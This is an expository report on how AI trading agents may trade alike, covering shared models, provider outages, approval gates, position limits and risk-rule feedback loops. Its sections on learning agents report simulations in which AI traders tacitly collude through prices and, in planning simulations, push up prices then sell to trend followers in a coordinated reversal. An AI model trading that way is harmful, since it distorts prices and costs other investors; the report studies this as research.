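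Suppose five advice apps each have 20% of clients. Counting by brand gives an index of 0.20 and 2.9 effective investors. If three of the apps run on the same model, the shares by model are 60%, 20% and 20%, the index rises to 0.44, and the effective number falls to 2.4. Kohli considers 0.66 conservative for this reason. That would be right if the shares measured usage well, but the website visits suggest an error in the opposite direction. The share of agents on one model also determines how many a corrupted version could mislead, a risk Kohli simulates separately.

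AI models run on clouds, the data centres that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out, so two rival models in the same cloud can fail together. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of AI outages that includes 709 disruptions of between one hour and a day at 17 model developers from January 2025 to October 2026. Among those with a stated cause, 27% began with a cloud supplier. However, 95% of status reports gave no cause, so the 27% probably represents only about ten incidents.

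### How a shared failure affects the market

Wu's registry lists 887 hours of disruptions at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic over those 22 months, or roughly one hour in twenty for each company, although many disruptions affected only part of the service.

Ten agents that supply most of the bids for a share might each be offline 5% of the time. If they depend on ten unrelated services, at least half of them will be offline at once for about one hour in 22 months. With a single shared service, all ten will be offline together for about 800 hours over the same period, although the average number of bidders is the same in both cases.

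While the agents are offline, the price can fall without any extra selling. Suppose that agents on one model had placed 70% of the earlier bids for the clothing retailer's shares at each price (30,000 at £9.00, 30,000 at £8.98 and 40,000 at £8.95). A pension fund selling 20,000 shares would normally receive £9.00 a share. Without the agents, the remaining bids cover only 9,000 shares at £9.00 and 9,000 at £8.98, so the fund's last 2,000 shares sell at £8.95. The remaining traders cannot easily tell a technical fault from bad news they have missed, so they may lower their own bids.

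Safeguards against lost connections can make the withdrawal more abrupt. If an agent loses its connection but its bid at £9.00 stays in the market, it may buy from better-informed sellers after bad news. Trading systems can therefore cancel all open orders when a connection drops. This protects each firm, but when a shared provider fails, it removes every affected firm's bids at the same moment.

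Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, have a more mixed effect. Suppose a sharp fall prompts 10,000 agents to consult a model that can answer 2,000 a minute. The last agents wait about five minutes, which spreads out the orders and may soften the first wave of selling. But the late answers may be based on outdated prices. If the agents' code retries every rejected request after exactly sixty seconds, requests rejected together will also return together. In Wu's registry, overload accounted for 19% of the disruptions with a known cause. Heavy demand during a market panic could therefore help cause an outage, though the registry provides no test of this.

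A model update can synchronise agents' trades even when nothing malfunctions. Suppose a provider replaces the model behind a name, and the new version gives profit warnings twice as much weight as the old one did. Every agent that uses that name may then try to sell shares in a retailer that had already issued a warning, although nothing new has happened to the retailer. Firms can often keep using a specific version, but when the provider retires it, they all have to switch by the same date. Updates are harder to study than outages because a provider can change a model without publishing when it did so, whereas status pages usually record when an outage began and ended.

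### Trading while ChatGPT was down

Outages work as natural experiments because they remove one tool, and their timing has little to do with share prices. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that during ChatGPT outages prices fluctuated less and trading volume fell significantly, with larger falls in volume for companies with fresh news. They concluded that investors were using ChatGPT to trade on information, and that over longer periods this made share prices more informative.

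*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 full ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, compared with trading in the same share at the same time on the previous five days. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in five-minute returns across the market explained 11.4% of their variation during outages and 17.0% at other times. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes similar work by other researchers, who found that private investors' trades followed the sentiment of AI-generated assessments except during outages.

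He interprets these findings as evidence that ChatGPT makes private investors' trades more alike. The price evidence is consistent with that, but the order-flow evidence is less clear. He found that private investors' net purchases were steadier when ChatGPT was working and took this as a sign of more correlated trades. Yet trades that rise and fall together make the total less steady, as the variance formula for a group of agents shows. Steadier purchases could reflect a constant shared lean towards buying or selling, or could arise because more people were trading and more of their differences cancelled out. The size of the imbalance between buying and selling did not change significantly.

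Markets also stayed liquid during the ChatGPT outages. The bid-ask spread narrowed by 2.5%, and volatility fell by 9%. Cheng, Lin and Zhao attribute the calmer prices to the absence of informed traders, while the paper by He attributes them to the absence of people who overreact together. As evidence, the paper by He shows that retail investors' selling predicted further price falls for a few minutes and then a partial recovery over several days, but only when ChatGPT was available.

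We can infer little from either explanation about what would happen if AI agents that post bids went offline. Both explanations concern people who asked a chatbot for advice, and the studies cannot identify which traders did so. The missing trading volume was also small. The effect of a group of traders dropping out depends on what they were doing, which is why *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2021) compares outages at Robinhood, a broker popular with inexperienced investors, with outages at traditional brokers.

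### Bots that kept trading

Wu provides the only direct evidence here on automated traders. The study covers bots that compete for small profits on the Ethereum blockchain, for example by buying a token on one exchange and selling it on another within a single transaction. The blockchain records both new trading programs and the trades they make, so Wu could examine the two separately across five million transactions.

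An eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic cut the number of operators releasing a new trading program to 67% of its usual level on the same day and to 66% two days later. But bots that were already running made 99% of their usual number of arbitrage trades during outage hours at any of the model developers, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Results from a second blockchain, Base, were similar.

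The bots do not consult a language model when they trade because it would be too slow. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds, and a successful bot decides within milliseconds, while a cloud language model takes several seconds to reply. Operators use language models to write the bots' code instead, so these bots are not AI trading agents in the full sense. An agent that asks a language model about every trade would have stopped during the outage. For these operators, the outage delayed many new programs at once. If they had all needed to fix the same fault, their bots would have kept making the same mistake for longer.

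Forced sales of borrowers' collateral ran at a quarter to a half of their normal rate during outages, which does not fit neatly with the other results. These sales come in bursts when prices fall, and the timing did not consistently match the start and end of the outages, so Wu leaves the shortfall unexplained.

### Cloud and exchange failures in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary technical faults have interrupted trading several times in the past fourteen months. Two of these failures, neither caused by AI agents, happened in late 2025. In October, a failure in Amazon's cloud disrupted the broker Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, among many other services. In November, a cooling system broke down at a Chicago data centre used by CME Group and halted its futures markets. Clancy (2025) reported in *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* that the effects spread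 to the firms that process clients' trades.

On 15 October 2026, a network fault at a facility in New Jersey cut off Nasdaq's data feeds for American shares. *Nasdaq network disruption hits US equities data feeds* (Holloway, 2026) reported that prices still rose, so the loss of a major feed does not have to end in a sell-off. In November, Microsoft's email, Teams and AI assistant Copilot failed. *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) described trading desks switching to phone calls, and *Microsoft outage disrupts structured notes trading* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found confirmations stuck in outboxes. Although Copilot was down, the reported delays came from the loss of email. On 25 November, a fault in the Intercontinental Exchange's own trading platform affected futures and privately negotiated trades. The notice reproduced in *Intercontinental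 Exchange* (Pingoru, 2026) gave no cause and did not mention AI.

These episodes show that many firms can lose a service together, but not how AI agents behave when it happens. Traders who stay connected may also hold back. On 25 February 2011, the main market for some European shares did not open until after midday. Other venues were open, but prices there hardly moved, and *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) argues that no real price formation took place without the main market. Agents that take prices from one exchange might pause in the same way, even if their own models and connections were working.

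### What a backup provider solves

A second model provider is the obvious protection against an outage. If disruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic had been independent, they would have overlapped for only about 46 hours in the 22 months Wu covers. A firm that could switch between the two would then have been cut off far less often than a firm that relied on just one.

A backup provider helps less if it uses the same cloud as the main provider, or if every firm chooses the same backup. If trading agents' requests were split among providers in the same proportions as Kohli's consumer shares, and the largest provider's users all moved to the second largest after a failure, demand there would rise more than eightfold. That could well make the second provider fail too.

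Switching to a backup provider keeps bidders in the market, but it also makes agents' views more alike. If two providers each have half the market, Kohli's formula gives 2.3 effective investors. If one fails and its users move to the other, the number falls to 1.7. The users who switch may also want to adjust their holdings at the same time, because the new model will value some shares differently from the old one.

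Firms could limit this by choosing different backups or by falling back on simple rules that keep small bids in place without a language model. Some services may have no practical substitute. After the Microsoft outage, Malakian reported that people in the industry were wondering whether regulators would look more closely at the big communications providers (*It's incredible that, in reality, there is no backup to this*, 2026).

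### What supervisors can see and require

Gong notes that the OECD, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board have all warned about the financial industry's dependence on outside suppliers of AI. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to report serious technology failures, plan how they would leave a supplier, and keep a register of their technology contracts. European supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They can inspect those suppliers, recommend changes and fine companies that refuse to cooperate. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

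Britain's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. Suppliers that the Treasury designates must test whether they could withstand severe disruption, and must report major incidents to the Bank of England and the financial regulators, which can investigate them and order changes. But a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, proposed indicators of AI adoption and dependence on suppliers in October 2025. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and relied heavily on occasional surveys.

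A register of contracts could help a supervisor calculate a Herfindahl index for regulated firms. If firms also list their suppliers' suppliers, it could help the supervisor identify brands that rely on the same model. The register would not show which version of a model each agent runs or how much money is traded on the model's advice. It would also leave out private investors who consult a chatbot directly.

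Supervision can also depend on common suppliers. *Month-long power glitch hits key Apac trade surveillance tool* (Clancy, 2026) describes a fault in Nasdaq software that firms across Asia and the Pacific use to detect market abuse. Nasdaq restored the alerts, but users said the tools for testing and calibrating them were still disrupted.

Both regimes are also designed to keep services running, which addresses only one of the two effects of a common provider. A model that never failed could meet every resilience requirement and still produce the same assessment for most of a market's agents.

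## How learning agents come to act alike through market prices

Agents that share no model, data supplier or provider can still come to trade alike because they learn from the same prices. The main evidence concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different trades, records what each one earned, and shifts towards those that earned most. Each agent's orders move the price and change what the others earn, so every agent's training depends partly on its rivals.

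Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found in simulations that learning agents can settle into cautious trading and earn more than they would in competition, without communicating. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, explains that no data are available on which traders rely on which algorithms, so market records cannot yet show whether this happens in real markets.

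### One step of learning

Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each market situation and a column for each order size. Each cell contains a Q-value, an estimate of the profit the agent will make now and later if it places that order in that situation. After every trade, the agent updates one cell:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \rho\, Q_{\text{next}})$$

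Here $\pi$ is the profit from the trade and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest Q-value in the next situation. The discount factor $\rho$ sets how much later profits count, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight of the newest experience. Dou and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.95 and $\alpha$ to 0.01.

Suppose a large order has a Q-value of £2,000 and makes a £300 profit, and the best order in the next situation also has a Q-value of £2,000. The large order's new Q-value is 0.99 × 2,000 + 0.01 × (300 + 0.95 × 2,000) = £2,002. One good trade raises the estimate by only £2, so learning takes many trades.

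The agent usually places the order with the highest Q-value, but sometimes it picks one at random. Without this exploration, it might never discover that another order pays better. The random choices become rarer over time and eventually stop.

### A market with two learning traders

In each period of the basic simulation, two agents trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, and both know its exact value in advance. Noise traders place random orders. Long-term investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below the asset's average value and selling when it is above. A market maker, who takes the other side of trades, sets the price after seeing the total orders. Each agent's table has 46,500 cells, one for each combination of the asset's current value, the previous period's value and price, and 15 possible order sizes.

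When there are many long-term investors, each unit that the agents buy raises the price by a nearly constant amount, $\lambda$. If the asset is worth $d$ more than average and the agents buy $X$ units in total, they earn $d - \lambda X$ on each unit. Among $N$ competitors, each does best by ordering

$$x = \frac{d}{(N+1)\lambda}$$

which is $d/3\lambda$ for two agents. A cartel, which maximises joint profit, would have each of them order only $d/4\lambda$. But each member would then be tempted to cheat. By raising its order by half, it could earn 12.5% more while its partner earned 25% less.

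Dou and colleagues measured collusion on a scale from 0 (the profit of competitors) to 1 (the profit of a cartel). In a market with little noise, the agents scored about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than competitors would. Even a two-member cartel would earn only 12.5% more than competitors. The table shows what the reported profit implies for prices if the agents always respond to $d$ in the same proportion.

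| Two agents | Each agent's order | How far the price moves towards the true value | Profit compared with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $0.33\,d/\lambda$ | 67% | 100% |
| Learning agents, little noise | $0.29\,d/\lambda$ | 58% | about 110% |
| Cartel | $0.25\,d/\lambda$ | 50% | 112.5% |

Prices therefore reflect less of what the agents know. The long-term investors pay for this, losing about 108 units of money per period while each agent earns 54. Dou and colleagues found that prices were less accurate and liquidity was lower in simulations with more collusion.

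### Retaliation in quiet markets

The agents learn to cooperate without being programmed to. Early in training, when both agents choose mostly at random, large orders earn the most. As random choices become rarer, both agents keep placing large orders, which push the price close to the true value and leave little profit, so the Q-values of large orders slowly fall. Eventually, small orders have the higher Q-value in one situation, when the previous price responded only moderately to the asset's value. If both agents then place small orders, the price again responds moderately, so the same situation recurs and small orders remain profitable.

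After a strong price response, large orders still have the highest Q-value, so both agents place them. This works like a punishment, because an agent that trades too aggressively makes the next period less profitable for both. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by disturbing the market after training. A surprise order from noise traders, equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order, had no effect on the agents. Surprises of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% made both agents trade more aggressively in the next period, and by similar amounts, but the response was much weaker a period later. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' tables, the collusion score fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the agents were coordinating through the price.

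The disturbance also shows how prices can synchronise agents. An outside trader's order moved the price and both agents responded at once, although neither had changed its behaviour beforehand. In Gong's terms this is execution coupling, which the agents here learned from experience. Their orders increased by less than 5% on average.

### Shared caution in noisy markets

When Dou and colleagues made the noise traders' orders a thousand times larger, the price revealed too little about a rival's trades for retaliation to work. The agents still earned more than they would have by competing, this time because of a bias in how they learned.

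Suppose the large order in the earlier example has a Q-value of £2,000 and a smaller order has a Q-value of £1,980. The large order earns £100 on average, but noise adds or subtracts £5,000 with equal probability. If noise traders happen to buy when the agent buys, the agent pays too much and loses £4,900. The Q-value of the large order falls to £1,950, so the agent switches to the smaller order and seldom tries the large one again, which leaves the low estimate largely uncorrected. If the noise traders sell instead, the agent makes £5,100 and the Q-value rises to £2,050. The agent then keeps placing the large order, and later results bring the estimate back down.

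Large orders are more exposed to noise, so agents abandon them too often. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and call retaliation "artificial intelligence". When they forced one agent to trade more for a single period, it earned more and its rival earned less, but the rival did not respond. In the quiet market, both agents responded to the same test by trading aggressively in the next period, and both earned less.

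Collusion was weakest at intermediate levels of noise. With very few long-term investors, only the learning bias appeared, no matter how low the noise was. Agents in that market already have to trade carefully to avoid revealing what they know, so they can learn little about their rivals from the price.

### When the agents differ

Model heterogeneity matters most for the learning bias. No threat of retaliation protects a cautious agent, so its extra profit depends on its rivals making the same mistake. An article in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, attributed the shared bias to the foundation models on which firms build their traders. The simulations do not test that explanation, because each agent fills in its own table and uses no foundation model. Since the agents share only a learning rule, two firms could acquire the same bias from separately written software.

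In the 2024 version of their paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe homogenisation as "instrumental, though not necessary" for collusion. They varied the two agents' learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. A lower rate averages over more experience, which reduces the bias but slows training. In quiet markets, each agent did best when both used 0.01, with a collusion score of 0.743 each, and neither could gain by changing its rate alone.

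In noisy markets, the agents faced a prisoner's dilemma. Either could gain by switching to a less biased algorithm if its rival did not, but if both switched, they would compete away much of their profit. Dou and colleagues then let the agents learn which rate to use, and found that the agents could jointly settle on less advanced algorithms.

This suggests that diversity among learning agents may not last, though the evidence is limited. The agents differed in only one setting, and they could try out algorithms over a very long training period. A real firm makes few such choices. A newcomer with a better algorithm could also profit from established agents that trade too cautiously.

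Other details of an algorithm can matter as much. *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* (Han, 2021) studied Q-learning programs that set product prices. Prices were close to the competitive level when the programs learned from randomly selected past experience, but favouring the latest experience easily restored higher prices. Dou and colleagues warn that simplifying algorithms by limiting their memory may prevent retaliation but make the learning bias worse.

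### Agents that plan ahead

Colluding agents in these simulations trade less than competing agents would, so they would also sell less on bad news. Agents that plan ahead may be more dangerous. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulations in which agents consider how today's trades will affect later market conditions. The market also contains arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited means, and trend followers.

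Suppose good news raises the value of the clothing retailer's shares from £10.00 to £10.50. The agents buy together and push the price to £11.00. The rise attracts trend followers, and the agents sell to them before the price returns to £10.50. Bad news can set off the same process in reverse. Goldstein (2026), in slides for the central bank forum, describes the coordinated sale as a "crash-like reversal". Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents the strategy as a way to manipulate trend followers.

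A coordinated bubble is harder to sustain than cautious trading. Once the price is far too high, each agent can gain by selling before the others. And if no bubble forms, the agents have few ways to punish a rival that failed to join in. The simulated agents overcame both problems by using a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating.

This result raises more concern about synchronised trading than the earlier one, because the agents all buy together and then sell together. But the result depends on the other investors. The agents converged on destabilising strategies when trend following was strong, and arbitrageurs with more money could make such strategies unprofitable. Goldstein describes the study as work in progress.

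### Trading alike and colluding

High correlation between agents' trades is not evidence of collusion. In the two-agent market, both agents receive the same value and trade in the same direction. If each orders a fixed multiple of $d$, their trades have a correlation of 1 whether they order the competitive amount or the cartel amount. Collusion changes the size of the orders but not their correlation.

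Agents can also collude while trading differently. Suppose two agents take turns, with one ordering $d/2\lambda$ in odd periods and the other in even periods. Each earns $d^2/4\lambda$ every second period, or $d^2/8\lambda$ on average, as much as in the cartel. Yet they never trade in the same period, and their trades have zero correlation. Conversely, ten funds that sell on the same misreported profit figure trade alike without colluding, and may all lose money.

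Competition authorities traditionally detect collusion by looking for communication or intent, but these agents have neither. A supervisor would therefore need to look at profits and at how agents respond when a rival trades more than usual. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and these agents have made none.

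Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Agents must earn more than competitors, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection is stronger for the learning bias than for retaliation. Agents that retaliate discourage rivals from deviating, whereas agents with the learning bias underestimate large orders and benefit because their rivals do too. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that an influential earlier study of pricing algorithms might not have counted this as collusion, but the distinction makes little difference to investors who trade at a distorted price.

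### How far the results apply to real markets

Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. If each period lasted one second, that would be between about two and a half years and more than 6,000 years of trading on the London Stock Exchange. Dou and colleagues point out that firms train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them. But agents trained separately by two firms have no experience of each other, so learned retaliation might not work when they meet. The learning bias could survive separate training more easily, because noise alone can produce it.

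Real markets also have many more traders. In the 2024 version of the paper, profits in quiet markets fell from 97% of a cartel's to 87% as the number of agents rose from two to six. That overstates the decline in coordination, because adding traders also lowers the profit they would earn by competing. By the formula above, two competitors would earn 89% of a cartel's profit and six would earn 49%, so both groups of agents captured roughly three-quarters of the possible gain from colluding rather than competing. In the 2025 version, which covered up to nine agents, collusion in quiet markets weakened once there were more than four.

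Goldstein argues that simulations with algorithms are more credible than laboratory experiments with people, because algorithms do not behave differently in a laboratory. That is reasonable for Q-learning, but the simulated market can still differ from a real one. Real agents rarely know the exact value of an asset, and their estimates usually differ, which would make it harder to tell from the price whether a rival had traded too much.

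A more realistic simulation produced nearly the opposite behaviour. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) simulated a market based on data for ten American shares. Its agents used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network and lets agents choose any position size. They made prices more efficient and improved liquidity, though less than fully rational traders would have. As competition grew, they increased their positions too aggressively.

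Gufler and colleagues gave their agents no information that depended on past trades, so the agents could not retaliate. The results are therefore not evidence against retaliation. They do count against the idea that learning agents are always too cautious, because the learning bias can arise without a record of past trades.

They trace the agents' errors to training. While agents explore, their random orders add noise to prices and obscure what the others are trying to learn. After training, the random orders stop and the agents respond to the same public signals, so their trades become more alike. An agent that learned among rivals trading partly at random can therefore underestimate how many others will want the same shares at the same time.

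## How approvals, limits and risk rules join or separate trades

Shared models, data and price histories can lead agents to recommend the same trades. Whether the agents then trade alike also depends on the controls between a recommendation and an order. These controls, which Gong represents with the function $\Lambda_i$, include approvals, order splitting, emergency stops and position limits, which cap how much a fund may hold. They also include stop-losses, which sell a holding once its price falls to a set level, and risk overlays, which cut holdings when volatility or losses pass a limit. Any of these controls can separate trades that would have happened together, but some can also synchronise trades that would otherwise be unrelated.

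### Separate approvals and a common gate

Suppose agents at 1,000 funds make identical recommendations every day, either to buy or to sell 1,000 of the clothing retailer's shares, with equal probability. Write $D$ for the recommendation, +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. A manager at each fund approves it with probability $a$, independently of the other managers. If $g_i$ is 1 when the manager of fund $i$ approves and 0 otherwise, the realised trade is $q_i = g_i D$. Trades average zero, so their correlation is

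$$\mathrm{corr}(q_i, q_j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g_i g_j D^2]}{\mathbb{E}[g_i^2 D^2]} = \frac{a^2}{a} = a$$

The numerator is the probability that both funds trade, and the denominator is the probability that a given fund trades. The trades have a correlation of only $a$, even though the recommendations have a correlation of 1.

Independent approval lowers the correlation and reduces the selling, but it does not add any buyers. With $a = 0.5$, about 500 funds sell on a day when the agents recommend selling, and no fund buys. The market receives about 500,000 shares, the same as if every manager had approved half of the order, which would have left the correlation at 1.

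Now suppose that all the funds trade through one broker, whose risk system either lets every order through or blocks them all. Both funds then trade with probability $a$ instead of $a^2$, and the correlation is $a/a = 1$. The market receives either a million shares or none. Many real arrangements lie somewhere in between. If the approvals themselves have a correlation of $c$, the correlation between trades is

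$$a + c(1-a)$$

or 0.7 when $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$.

If the agents' recommendations are unrelated, a common gate makes the funds trade at the same time but does not make them all buy or all sell. The failed data feed in the earlier example had the same effect.

A common gate can, however, push funds to trade in the same direction if it treats purchases and sales differently. Suppose the 1,000 agents' recommendations are unrelated, but on one day in ten every fund's risk rules forbid purchases. On those days about 500 funds sell and nobody buys. The correlation between two funds' trades over the whole period is only 0.024, but this reduces the effective number of independent agents from 1,000 to about 40.

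### Reviewers who see the same alert

One advantage of human approval is that some people take longer than others, so orders that would have arrived within a second may be spread over an hour. Another is that it filters out mistakes. If every agent misses the footnote about closing old shops, but each manager independently has a 70% chance of noticing it, only about three funds in ten sell by mistake.

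Both advantages depend on the reviewers acting separately. A sharp fall in the retailer's shares may set off price alerts at every fund, so managers who would normally read their agents' proposals at different times all read them within a few minutes. They see the same falling price and headlines, so they are more likely to make similar decisions. A manager who checks the proposal with a chatbot built on the agent's own model gains little from the second opinion.

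This is an inference about how people review trades, not a measured effect. Kohli makes a related assumption in a simulation, based on research into private investors' attention. The chance that a client consults the agent there rises from 10% after a flat day to 70% after a market move four times the usual size. In the approval formula, shared attention could raise both $a$ and $c$ during a crisis. For identical recommendations, the correlation between trades would rise from 0.3 on a quiet day with $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0$ to 0.9 in a panic with $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$.

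The broker Robinhood now offers its customers this choice between approval and autonomy. It had some 27 million funded customers when it began letting them connect AI agents to a separate trading account in May, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Customers receive an alert when an agent trades, and they can pause trading at any time. In September the company announced its own agents for millions of users, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*.

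Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises a review of each trade before the agent places it, with approvals on by default. But Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says customers who connect an outside agent can tell it to trade without asking. It also warns that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". An alert sent after a trade lets the customer prevent the next one, but by then the first order has already affected the price.

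### Limits that apply to one firm at a time

Regulators required automatic checks on orders long before language models could trade. Wang and Saxena cite Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Union's RTS 6 requires firms that use trading algorithms to check orders before sending them and have a kill function that can cancel any unfilled order.

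Firms may not have extended these safeguards to AI. In a Wolters Kluwer survey that Wang and Saxena also cite, 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found no position limit or stop-loss outside the language model. None of the seven could place orders, so anyone who connected one to a broker would also have to add the limits. Some brokers provide their own checks. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings before the agent places it, though a warning does not restrict the agent as a limit would.

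Even strict limits of this kind do little about synchronised trading, because they apply to each firm's orders separately. In the earlier example of ten funds selling the retailer's shares at once, every order could have been well within its fund's limits. Position limits can also act as the one-sided gate described above. If each fund may hold no more than 5% of its portfolio in the retailer, the funds already at that limit can sell but not buy. When the price falls, the limit blocks some purchases that would have supported it, until the fall has brought those funds' holdings below 5%.

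### Trading records from one company

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how such controls work in practice. It analyses 2,627 positions, mostly in cryptocurrencies, that four of the company Hygentra's trading agents opened and closed between February and August 2026. The authors work for Hygentra, so they were assessing their own product. Only 18% of the positions involved real orders, all from 21 July onwards. The rest were simulated at live prices and could not have moved the market.

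From 9 May, Hygentra ran a second copy of each agent alongside the first. When the second copy opened a position, the first already held one in the same asset and direction 31% of the time. Naja and colleagues say the copies did not duplicate each other and most of the models' outputs differed. This suggests that agents with the same design can still trade differently, but the 31% is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Six coins accounted for 89% of the trades. If the first copy held three positions spread evenly over six coins, each equally likely to be a bet on a rise or a fall, an unrelated agent would match one of them 25% of the time.

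The second copies also weakened the position limit. Each agent could hold at most five positions at once, but the limit applied to each run separately, so an agent with two runs could hold ten. The limit also failed in one of the 24 runs, where an agent reached seven positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days.

The agents followed four different strategies, but three of them had similar stop-losses. The typical stop was 0.8% from the opening price for the momentum agent, 1% for the breakout and trend-following agents, and 3.9% for the agent that bets on reversals. The first three agents, if they had bought the same coin at the same price for different reasons, would therefore have sold it after nearly the same fall. The stops mostly worked as intended, and 97.5% of the agents' total losses fell within the limits they had declared in advance.

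Between 13 and 25 August, during a move to new infrastructure, a configuration setting switched off the trading engine's stop-losses and profit targets. The agents shared the engine, so they lost these controls at the same time. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on each of two days in that period. Other processes, which reconcile the company's records with the exchange's, closed 30 positions instead. Leaving out the affected trades changes the breakout agent's summed returns from a gain of 9.9 percentage points to a loss of 4.7.

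When the shared stop-loss engine failed, agents that would have left their positions at various times during the rally stayed in them together. After restarting, the engine recorded overdue stops at their declared levels, so some recorded losses may be smaller than they would have been at market prices. The episode involved one company and few trades, but a similar failure at a large broker could leave many more agents without stop-losses.

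### How a price fall feeds on itself

Stop-losses and risk overlays can do more than synchronise sales. If the sales push the price down, they can trigger further sales. Suppose an initial fall of size $F$ causes automatic selling that lowers the price by a further $kF$. That second fall causes a third of $k^2F$, and so on. The fraction $k$ is the loop gain. Everything after the initial fall adds up to $k$ times the total, so the total $T$ satisfies $T = F + kT$, which gives

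$$T = F + kF + k^2F + \dots = \frac{F}{1-k}$$

An initial fall of 1% grows to 2% with $k = 0.5$, to 5% with $k = 0.8$, and to 10% with $k = 0.9$. The closer the gain is to 1, the more a small increase in it adds to the total fall. If $k$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it.

Kohli derives the gain from how a typical rule works. Suppose a fund worth £100 is meant never to fall below £75, which leaves a cushion of £25. It holds twice the cushion, or £50, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth £49.50 and the fund £99.50. The cushion is now £24.50, so the rule allows only £49 in shares, and the fund sells 50p worth. Many American institutions used rules of this type, called portfolio insurance, before the crash of 1987.

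The loop gain is then the product of three quantities:

$$k = u\,\varepsilon\,\lambda$$

Here $u$ is the wealth of funds that follow the rule, as a share of the market's value. The fund sells 0.5% of its wealth for each 1% fall in prices, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$. $\lambda$ is the percentage by which prices fall when investors sell 1% of the whole market. If $u$ is 20% and $\lambda$ is 5, the gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. If the rule spreads to funds with 32% of the market, the gain rises to 0.8. It reaches 1 at 40%, which Kohli calls the critical share. As more funds adopt the rule, the same initial fall in prices leads to a much larger total fall, even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

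The formula assumes that the gain stays constant during the fall. Kohli points out that when each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, the gain shrinks as selling builds up, which limits the cascade. Higher volatility raises the gain because it makes prices more sensitive to each sale. In a simulation where every agent used risk rules and agents managed a fifth of the market, the estimated gain reached only 0.06. That estimate averages over calm and turbulent days, but it suggests that 0.5 and 0.8 are better read as illustrations than as forecasts.

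### Why similar risk rules fire together

A volatility target tells a fund to hold fewer shares when prices become more volatile. Kohli's simulated agents multiply their normal holdings by

$$\ell = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\sigma^{\star}}{\hat{\sigma}}\right\}$$

where $\sigma^{\star}$ is the client's target and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the estimated volatility of the client's portfolio. The targets look diverse. A cautious client who normally keeps 30% of a portfolio in shares has a target of 6% a year, and a bold client with 90% in shares has a target of 18%. But the volatility of each portfolio also depends on how many shares it contains. The two effects cancel, so both clients start to sell when the estimated volatility of the shares themselves passes 20%. At 25%, both cut their exposure by a fifth, apart from small differences in which shares they own.

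The agents also estimate volatility in the same way. Every day they update it with

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{new}} = 0.94\,\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{old}} + 0.06\,r^2$$

where $r$ is the day's return. Suppose the estimate stands at exactly 20% a year, or about 1.26% a day, when share prices drop by 5%. The new estimate is about 1.73% a day, and every client with a volatility target cuts exposure by 27%. None of them needs to have formed a view on whether shares are cheap. A fund that gave the newest return half as much weight would cut by only 17%, so even a modest difference in settings separates the trades somewhat.

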